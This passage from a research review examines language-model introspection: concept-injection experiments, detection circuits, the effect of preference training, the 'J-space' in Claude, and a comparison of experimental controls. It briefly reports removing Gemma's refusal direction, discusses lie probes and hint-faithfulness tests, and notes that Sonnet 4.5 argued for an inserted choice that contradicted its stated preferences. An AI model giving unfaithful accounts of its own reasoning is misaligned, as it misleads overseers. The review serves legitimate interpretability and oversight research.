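| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
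| Part along $d$ from the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder from the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Both exchanges had effects of similar size, so a good deal of the signal lies outside $d$.

Another test used pairs of concepts, $A$ and $B$. The researchers injected the difference $A - B$ and, separately, its opposite $B - A$. Suppose that the model reports an injection whenever the vector reaches far enough along a single direction $w$. Since

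$$w \cdot (A - B) = -\,w \cdot (B - A)$$

at most one of the two can succeed. Yet both succeeded for 23.3% of pairs of usually detected concepts, and for 3.2% of pairs of usually missed ones.

This rules out a single direction that pushes the model toward "yes" as the full explanation. A mechanism that measures only the size of a vector would also respond to both a vector and its opposite, but the researchers tested vector size separately and rejected that explanation. A looser kind of leakage, in which many different directions each weaken the "no", is harder to exclude, and the circuit they found works in roughly that way. If the gates support "no" as an answer to many kinds of questions, weakening them should make the model more likely to say yes in general, even if its answers to plain factual questions are too firm to change.

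### What preference training adds

The ability to tell injected trials from clean ones appears only after a certain kind of training. The base version of Gemma produced reports of an injection on 42.3% of clean trials and about 40% of injected ones.

To find when this changes, the researchers compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The model still could not tell the trials apart after supervised training on example responses, but it could after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. To find which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers ran their own short training on the supervised version, using 5,000 pairs. The table shows detections minus false alarms.

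| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Official version after supervised training | −11.5 points |
| Official version after DPO | +9.8 points |
| Further training with DPO | +14.4 points |
| Further training on the preferred responses alone | −13.5 points |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The effect seems to depend on the contrast between a better and a worse response rather than on their subject. Training on any one subject area in the data produced some of the effect, and leaving out any one area did not eliminate it. This training therefore probably did not teach OLMo anything about injections as such.

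A plausible explanation is that preference training gives the model a firm default answer. In Gemma's base version, the leading gate responds much more weakly to injections, so the carriers have a weaker default "no" to act on. Base models may already be sensitive to the change itself, since in the experiment by Rubin and colleagues described earlier, an OLMo base model could often identify which of nine sentences they had altered. If so, preference training adds a way for that sensitivity to affect a yes-or-no answer.

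The researchers suspected that training models to refuse certain requests also makes them deny having thoughts to report. Earlier work had found a single direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. When the researchers removed this direction from Gemma and injected concepts at a lower strength than in the main experiments, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept on 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

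The removal raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.78, calculated with the formula for yes-or-no answers, but the model may not have become better at detecting injections. D-prime was 1.81 after the removal. Its value before the removal depends on the true false-alarm rate, which was measured at 0%. If the true rate was one in a thousand, d-prime was already 1.85. The signal may therefore have stayed the same while the model became more likely to report it, which fits the researchers' view that refusal had been suppressing reports. The gates kept their usual pattern after the removal, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

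The researchers got a still larger gain by training a single vector that stays on throughout. It raised detection by 74.7 points on 100 concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. They attribute the gain mainly to a more assertive style of reporting, not to a new way of detecting injections.

### Whether something changed, and where

The carriers and gates come from transcoders, which only approximate the model's computation. Zou and colleagues studied attention heads directly, in three smaller models. In their task, the model must say which of ten marked words the researchers altered, or answer "none". They scored only the first output token, so the model couldn't infer the answer from text it had already written, and no judge had to interpret a reply.

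Attention heads matter more here than in Gemma 3 27B, probably because of the task. The injection affects one word in the list, and only attention can carry information from that word to the position where the model answers.

Zou and colleagues found two groups of heads. The first group, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, controls whether the model names any position at all. The researchers trained a selection procedure to pick these heads. Copying the heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean one made the model name positions more often, and copying clean outputs into an injected run made it answer "none" more often. The second group, one or two "router heads" in a later layer, helps determine which position the model names. These heads attend to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers redirected that attention to another word, the model most often named that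 word's position, though less reliably in Gemma.

They then ran a crossed test, starting from a clean run and replacing the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, such as the third word, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another, such as the seventh. The table gives the models' ordinary accuracy, followed by the results of this crossed test.

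| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position after an ordinary injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| "None" on clean trials | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Crossed test: names the gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Crossed test: names the router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Crossed test: names any given other position | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

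When the models named a position, it was the router heads' position about three-quarters of the time in Qwen, two-thirds in Gemma and half in Llama, and seldom the gate heads' position. In the opposite arrangement, the router heads carried the position of a real injection but the gate heads had their clean values. All three models then answered "none" much more often than after an ordinary injection, so they often failed to report where the change had happened even though that information was present.

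Zou and colleagues argue that this is evidence against the model translating the change directly into an answer, and so supports calling the process metacognitive in a functional sense. The result does show that the report depends on more than the location signal. But any task with a "none" option needs something to decide between "none" and the other answers. A model looking for the one misspelled word in a list would presumably need it too, and nobody would call that metacognition. Applying the same changes to the same heads during a spelling task would show whether their role is specific to internal states.

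Their controls raise a similar difficulty. Random vectors of the same length produced almost no correct answers in Qwen and Gemma and 6.7% in Llama. They also produced no more reports than clean trials did. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. However, they injected the vectors in the first few layers, at three to six times the length of the original activation, and a random vector added that early may carry no information that later layers can use, however long it is. Replacing a listed word with the concept word, without an injection, also produced few correct answers. This rules out the possibility that the model was simply reading the word, but a replacement would hardly stand out in a list of unrelated words.

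They also compared concepts that the models located well with those they located badly. For the well-located concepts, the largest change in what the gate heads could read was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as big, but the heads picked it up 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. So the heads respond more strongly to some directions than to others, rather than only to the length of a vector.

### Representations that a model can put into words

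These circuits show how a model produces one kind of report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines the broader question of which internal states a model can report. It studies several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what a small change to the residual stream at one layer does to the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

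$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The averaging keeps directions that generally lead to a word and drops those that do so only in one unusual context.

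Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and it has meaningful content only from roughly a third of the way through the layers until just before the end.

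When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the J-space before the answer. When they replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", the model said rugby. To test whether this effect was specific to the J-space, they split ordinary concept vectors into the part inside it, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the part outside it. With both parts scaled to the same size, the inside part put the new answer among the model's top five choices 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part. The outside part's effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space later.

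The same states respond to instructions. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it could hold "orange" in its J-space. When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

The J-space also takes part in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, replacements produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

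One representation can also serve several purposes. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about the capital, language and continent as if they were about China. But across 16 kinds of question, the replacement worked on only 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when they doubled its strength. It usually failed when the original concept was weak in the J-space, so the lens probably misses some of what the model uses.

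Gurnee and colleagues also identified attention heads that are unusually good at carrying J-space content between positions. Removing the top 1% of these heads cut reports of injected concepts from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce them. In the experiments on injected thoughts, this links the J-space only to identifying a thought, not to detecting one, because the researchers had already written the claim of a detection into the model's reply and measured whether the model named the concept.

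The model can do much of its work without the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage after researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, and it became much worse at writing summaries and sonnets. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space and gave it a Spanish passage. The model identified the passage as French but continued it in fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage, so detecting an oddity in text does not seem to need the J-space.

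The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they find many parallels but also list differences, such as the model's lack of the loops that keep brain activity going without new input. Some of the experiments grew out of their suggestions, so the commentary is not entirely independent.

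In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, another invited commentator, prefers to call the J-space an approximation to the model's working memory. He finds the experiments that replace an intermediate concept in multi-step reasoning especially convincing. In his team's reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, replacing the intermediate concept was about as effective as replacing the final answer on some of the prompts he examined. The result for Claude was clearer, with the intermediate concept having its effect at earlier layers. Nanda also expects the lens to produce false positives and to miss concepts that have no single-token name. The method may not work on every model, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller one.

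### Available for report is not yet one's own

When "Spanish" is in the J-space, the model can say that the passage is Spanish and use that fact in reasoning. This is close to Block's idea of access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes this connection but doesn't claim that Claude has experiences. However, "Spanish" is about the passage, and second-order access would require something about the model's own representation of the passage.

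Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space contains higher-order representations or just first-order ones that are easier to reach. Dehaene and Naccache similarly distinguish global availability of information from self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself. They think Claude clearly has global availability, but see only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring.

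The most interesting of these signs appeared when the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always entered the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there on 93% of trials, and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither kind of word ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

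"Damn" has roughly the right content for a meta-representation, since it could be a reaction to the model's failure to suppress a thought. But it could equally be a reaction to the instruction, because people who read "don't think about the bridge" expect to fail. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure causes words like "damn". Suppression almost always failed, so they had few successes to compare with. Researchers could create successes by removing the bridge from the J-space, then check whether "damn" disappears too.

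Their results on descriptions of experience also give a reason not to read self-knowledge into the J-space. When they removed its contents, the models' descriptions of their own experience became flatter and more mechanical, but so did their descriptions of other people's experiences.

### An alarm or a representation

The components of Gemma's detection circuit represent fairly ordinary things. A carrier that responds to geological terms represents something about rocks. Many of the gates are active just before or during negative answers to questions, so they seem to represent that the answer is no. Neither represents the model's own processing. On this description, the circuit suppresses the "no" when there is enough unexpected activity just before the answer.

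The carriers may still represent "my state is unusual" as a group even though no single carrier does, just as pixels together can represent a face. This possibility makes Singh and colleagues' three signs more useful, because they concern what a signal responds to and how the model uses it, not what any one feature appears to mean.

The circuit generalises to some extent. It responds to hundreds of concepts, to vectors with their signs reversed, and to many differences between concepts, but these all come from the same kind of intervention. Random vectors had little effect on Claude in Lindsey's experiments or on the smaller models that Zou and colleagues tested. That is odd if the signal indicates that something is wrong with the model's processing, but expected if it indicates only that a concept is active where it doesn't belong.

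It is less clear that the signal can be separated from its cue. Zou and colleagues separated reporting a change from locating it, but both could be parts of an alarm. To test whether signal and cue are separate, a researcher could first record Gemma's gates while it answers ordinary questions such as "Is Paris in France?" If the gates become less active whenever the right answer is yes, they track the answer rather than the model's state. A harder test would use the obsessive sushi prompt described earlier, which makes a concept prominent without any injection. A signal for interventions should not respond to this prompt, but a signal for concepts that don't belong might.

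The evidence is weakest on whether other parts of the model use the signal. If a signal changes only the report, it is just an alarm, even if many components produce it. The researchers chose the gates because they push directly towards the word "no", so their effect on that word doesn't show whether they have a wider role. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, models trained to detect injections were no better at resisting them. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar gap when they inserted a choice into Sonnet 4.5's reply that went against its stated preferences. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, as though the model objected, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the choice.

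## What each control rules out

Most experiments on self-report look only at a model's answers, because tracing a circuit takes far more work. Each behavioural control described so far rules out some explanation of those answers, but no control rules out all of them. The following example compares the controls by applying them all to the same cases. Its models are imaginary and its figures are illustrative.

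### Seven imaginary reporters

An experimenter injects the concept "bread" into a model while it writes a short paragraph about trains. With the injection still on, she asks, "Has anyone injected a thought into you?" Seven models answer yes on 95% of these trials, for different reasons.

| Reporter | When it says yes |
|---|---|
| Yes-sayer | Always |
| Pushed model | When the vector is on, because the vector raises its score for "yes" on any question |
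| Self-reader | When the paragraph by the model in question wanders off its topic |
| Guesser | When the question mentions injected thoughts |
| Reciter | When someone asks about injections into it, because training taught it that people do this |
| Alarm | When an internal signal of irregularity is high and someone asks about injections into it |
| Monitor | When it represents its own state as unusual and someone asks about injections into it |

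Each model breaks its rule on 5% of trials, so its yes-rate is always 95% or 5%. The pushed model has the same rates because its log-odds of saying yes are −2.94 without the vector, a 5% chance, and the vector adds 5.89, which raises the chance to 95%.

The experimenter then runs seven controls. In sham trials, she injects nothing. In the second control, she injects "bread" but asks an unrelated question whose answer is no. In the third, she injects "bread" and asks whether someone has injected a second model, which wrote an ordinary paragraph. In the observer control, an unaltered copy of the model reads the transcript of an injected trial and says whether the writer received an injection. In the random-direction control, she injects a vector that represents no concept, tuned to change the model's output as much as "bread" does. In the odd-prompt control, she injects nothing but tells the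 model that it is obsessed with bread. Both the random vector and the odd prompt make the paragraph wander. Finally, she repeats the original test but stops the injection before asking the question.

In the first six controls, a yes is either wrong or available to someone with no access to the model's state. Their yes-rate $C$ can therefore stand in for the false-alarm rate:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.95) - \Phi^{-1}(C)$$

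$d'$ is 3.29 when $C$ is 5% and 0 when $C$ is 95%. "Yes" is the right answer after a lifted injection, so $d'$ compares the yes-rate on those trials with the yes-rate on sham trials. The table gives each yes-rate with $d'$ in brackets.

| Reporter | Sham | Unrelated question | Other model | Observer | Random direction | Odd prompt | Lifted injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-sayer | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) |
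| Pushed model | 5% (3.29) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (0) |
| Self-reader | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (3.29) |
| Guesser | 95% (0) | 5% (3.29) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) |
| Reciter | 95% (0) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) |
| Alarm † | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (3.29) |
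| Monitor † | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 5% (3.29) | 95% (0) | 95% (0) | 95% (3.29) |

† No behavioural control separates these two.

Of the 21 pairs, only the alarm and the monitor give the same answers in every condition. Sham trials, the unrelated question and the observer together distinguish every other pair, and the experimenter needs all three. Without sham trials, the reciter looks like the monitor, and without the observer, the self-reader looks like the monitor too. Without the unrelated question, the experimenter can't tell the yes-sayer from the guesser.

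Of the seven, only the monitor has second-order access, yet it scores 0 against the random direction and the odd prompt, while the pushed model scores 3.29 on both. These two controls show what triggers a report, and a monitor for unusual states should respond to any unusual state. Ferrara found that seven of eight small models reported a change more often after a random vector than after the intended intervention, though most of the random vectors matched the intervention only in length. Phi-4, for example, reported a change on 58.0% of trials after the random vector and 29.5% after the intervention. An alarm and a monitor would both respond to disturbance this way.

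If the monitor had a narrower representation, such as "someone has put a concept into me", it would give a negative result after the odd prompt and the random vector, and its results in the table would differ from the alarm's. But one could build a narrower alarm that responds only to some trace that inserted concepts leave, and the results would match again. Singh and colleagues therefore look for a monitoring mechanism that researchers can separate from the first-order one. They treat this separability as a practical sign of meta-representation, not as part of its definition, since some second-order theories don't require it.

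### How a control can miss its target

The table assumes that every control works as intended. But as explained earlier, a push towards yes can go undetected on a question that the model would otherwise answer with a very firm no. If the unrelated question started at log-odds of −10 instead of −2.94, the pushed model's $d'$ on it would be 3.79, higher than the monitor's.

If the answer to every question is no, a push towards yes looks the same as the general loss of certainty that Sridharan proposed. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B 20 questions meant to have the answer no, but without an injection it said yes to two of them. One was whether an ordinary household fire can destroy a diamond. With injections, it said yes to those two questions only 51.5% and 54.0% of the time. They asked each question only once without an injection, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it fits Sridharan's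 proposal. A balanced set of yes and no questions would test this properly.

The observer in the example is weak. The alarm's copy ignores the wandering paragraph because its rule concerns only itself. A more attentive reader would notice bread in a paragraph about trains and would match all seven reporters, including the monitor. The observer control therefore shows whether the answer was available in the text, but not how the model reached it. The simplest remedy is to supply the same paragraph on every trial, so that an observer can learn nothing from it.

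Binder, Song and their colleagues all used outside observers in their tests of language models. The essay *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* therefore overstates its complaint that such tests dropped the observers who made the 1977 result so informative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sets Binder's positive result beside a negative one about grammar. In the grammar study, researchers compared models' stated judgements of sentences with the probabilities that models assign to those sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models'. The essay's complaint is fairer for tests with injected concepts. Ferrara found only one earlier study with an independent reader of a model's output, and that study was about sampling temperature.

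Removing the injection exposes the pushed model only if it also removes the push. In a real transformer, stored keys and values could carry some of the push forward. The prompt also affects the results. In *Latent Introspection*, adding a poetic text about attention raised the chance of "yes" to 47% with no injection, and an injection then lowered it. The most accurate prompt, at 84%, was a vaguely worded question after meaningless filler text. An accurate description of the procedure with no added text gave 50.1%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. A control run under one prompt may therefore be little help in interpreting a test run under another.

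Asking a model where the injection was, instead of whether there was one, does not remove false alarms. In the ten-position task of Zou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's score on clean trials, where nothing was injected, varied widely across six ways of labelling the positions, which the average doesn't show. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the model answered "none" on only 13.3% of clean trials, and it usually named a position instead.

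### States that nobody injected

All seven reporters are tested on states that an experimenter created. A model could detect these perfectly and still be unable to report its ordinary states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of state in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to report the activation of a single neuron at a given word. They then compared its reports with the neuron's true activation on new text, and again after replacing that activation with another value while the model ran.

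| Natural values | Replaced values | What Tang and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Causal bypassing |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Anomaly detection |
| Accurate | Accurate | The report depends on the value itself |

Ordinary training on correct answers produced the pattern in the top row. The model had presumably learned to predict the neuron's activity from the text. For neurons in the second layer, at words close to the question, reports of replaced values correlated with those values at up to 0.86. For neurons in late layers, at words further back, the reports were no better than chance. Tang and colleagues then also replaced values at random during training and rewarded the model for reporting the replacements. This greatly improved its reports of replaced values and slightly improved its reports of natural ones.

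The post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* had called for this sort of intervention, one that changes a state and cannot plausibly produce a correct report except through that state. A randomly chosen number comes close to meeting this requirement. The post also predicts that grounded reports will hold up better in unfamiliar situations than stored self-descriptions. Tang and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since the new training helped more on Bengali text, where reports were poorer, than on English Wikipedia.

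None of this shows second-order access, and Tang and colleagues say they are aiming only for first-order awareness. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers absent from training. A neuron's value is also the kind of low-level state that Song and colleagues would exclude from introspection. But the paired test would be useful for larger states. Concept injection alone does not show that a model that notices an inserted thought about bread can also tell when it is thinking about bread ordinarily.

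### The same controls in other research

The results of lie probes, methods for eliciting knowledge and tests with planted hints have similar rival explanations, so each method can use a version of the same controls.

| Research line | Sham | Observer | Damage-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie probe | An instruction to deceive, with nothing to lie about. *In use* | A classifier trained on the same transcripts without activations. *Partly in use* | When steering, a random direction that changes answers as much. *Matched for size only* |
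| Elicited knowledge | Activations from a model that never learned the fact. *In use* | The same question and text without activations. *In use* | When editing an activation, a random vector that changes answers as much. *Random vectors in use* |
| Planted hint | A hint that did not change the answer. *In some studies* | A reader who judges from the text whether the hint mattered. *In use, with a weak reader* | A distraction that changes answers as often as the hint. *Missing* |
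| Self-report | The same question with no intervention. *Standard* | A reader of the input or the output. *Rare for injected states* | A random vector that changes the output as much. *Achieved in one model* |

For a lie probe, the sham in the table is Jayabahu's test with answers that state no value. Another kind of sham is to train the probe on shuffled labels, which shows how well it can do by luck. Ferrara trained his probes for interventions this way 200 times for each of two models. On 48 test cases, 5% of the shuffled probes still got at least about 62% right. A lie probe that scores 62% on a test that small may just be lucky.

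For lie probes, the closest thing to an observer control is Dingeto's use of questions that the model cannot answer. It doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting style or phrasing, which a classifier trained only on the transcripts could also pick up. A damage-matched control is relevant only when researchers steer with the probe's direction, because reading activations doesn't disturb the model.

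Work on elicited knowledge has better controls. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran both a sham control and an observer control for verbalizers, and both changed how we should interpret the scores.

The post on causal bypassing points out that a planted hint can supply the words of a correct report. A damage-matched control would address this. The experimenter could keep the Stanford professor in the prompt but have him comment on a different question, and add a confusing passage that changes as many answers as his opinion did. A model that tracks its influences should then name the passage, while one that repeats whatever looks like an influence will probably still name the professor.

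Ferrara knew of no earlier design that scored self-reports against a sham, a damage-matched vector and a reader of the model's output together. His own study only partly implements these controls, and its models did not beat the sham, which left little for the harder controls to test. Other studies have used different combinations of controls on models that do detect injections. Lederman and Mahowald asked their models about another model and about absurd claims, while *Latent Introspection* removed the injection and compared concept vectors with random ones of equal length. The missing experiment would apply all of these controls, along with Tang and colleagues' test of natural states, to one model that beats the sham. It should also include a copy trained to report the intervention, as Ferrara's study did, in case the result is negative.

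### How far each control reaches

| Control | Rival explanation | What passing it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, unanswerable questions | The probe is lucky or knows the facts itself | The state carries the information |
| Sham | Habit, guessing from the question, a recited description | The report varies with the state |
| Unrelated question | A general push towards yes | The effect is specific to this kind of question |
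| Lifted injection | A push or a misreading while the model processes the question | The earlier state left a trace that affects the answer |
| Natural and replaced values | Prediction from the text, or detection of tampering only | The report depends on the value itself |
| Observer of input and output | Reading the text | Privileged access |
| Question about another model | Yes to any question about injections | The report is specific to the model itself |
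| Random direction | A response to damage | The report is specific to the intended change |
| Odd prompt | A response to strange text | The report distinguishes an inner cause from an outer one |

The controls in the top row concern only first-order knowledge, such as knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The next four show that a report is linked to a state, but direct leakage can also produce that link. Only the observer control establishes privileged access, provided that the observer is strong and has a fair amount of computation.

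The bottom three controls bear on meta-representation because they narrow down what a report could be about. They cannot establish it, since a suitable alarm would pass any of them that a monitor passes. Ferrara's rules for interpreting results reflect this limit by telling researchers to make only the weakest claim whose conditions they have fully met. Even the strongest claim is only that the behaviour is "consistent with second-order access". It applies to a model that detects and names a change better than every control when its output has barely changed. An alarm that could also pass on the concept's name would meet these conditions.

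To learn more, the experimenter has to stop asking about injections and examine how the rest of the system uses the signal, as Singh and colleagues propose. The alarm as defined above would fail that test, because its signal affects only one kind of answer. If someone also connected the alarm to the model's stated confidence, then to checking its work, and then to the decision to ask for help, more of the system would use the signal as information about its own processing. With each connection, there would be less reason to deny that the alarm had become a monitor.
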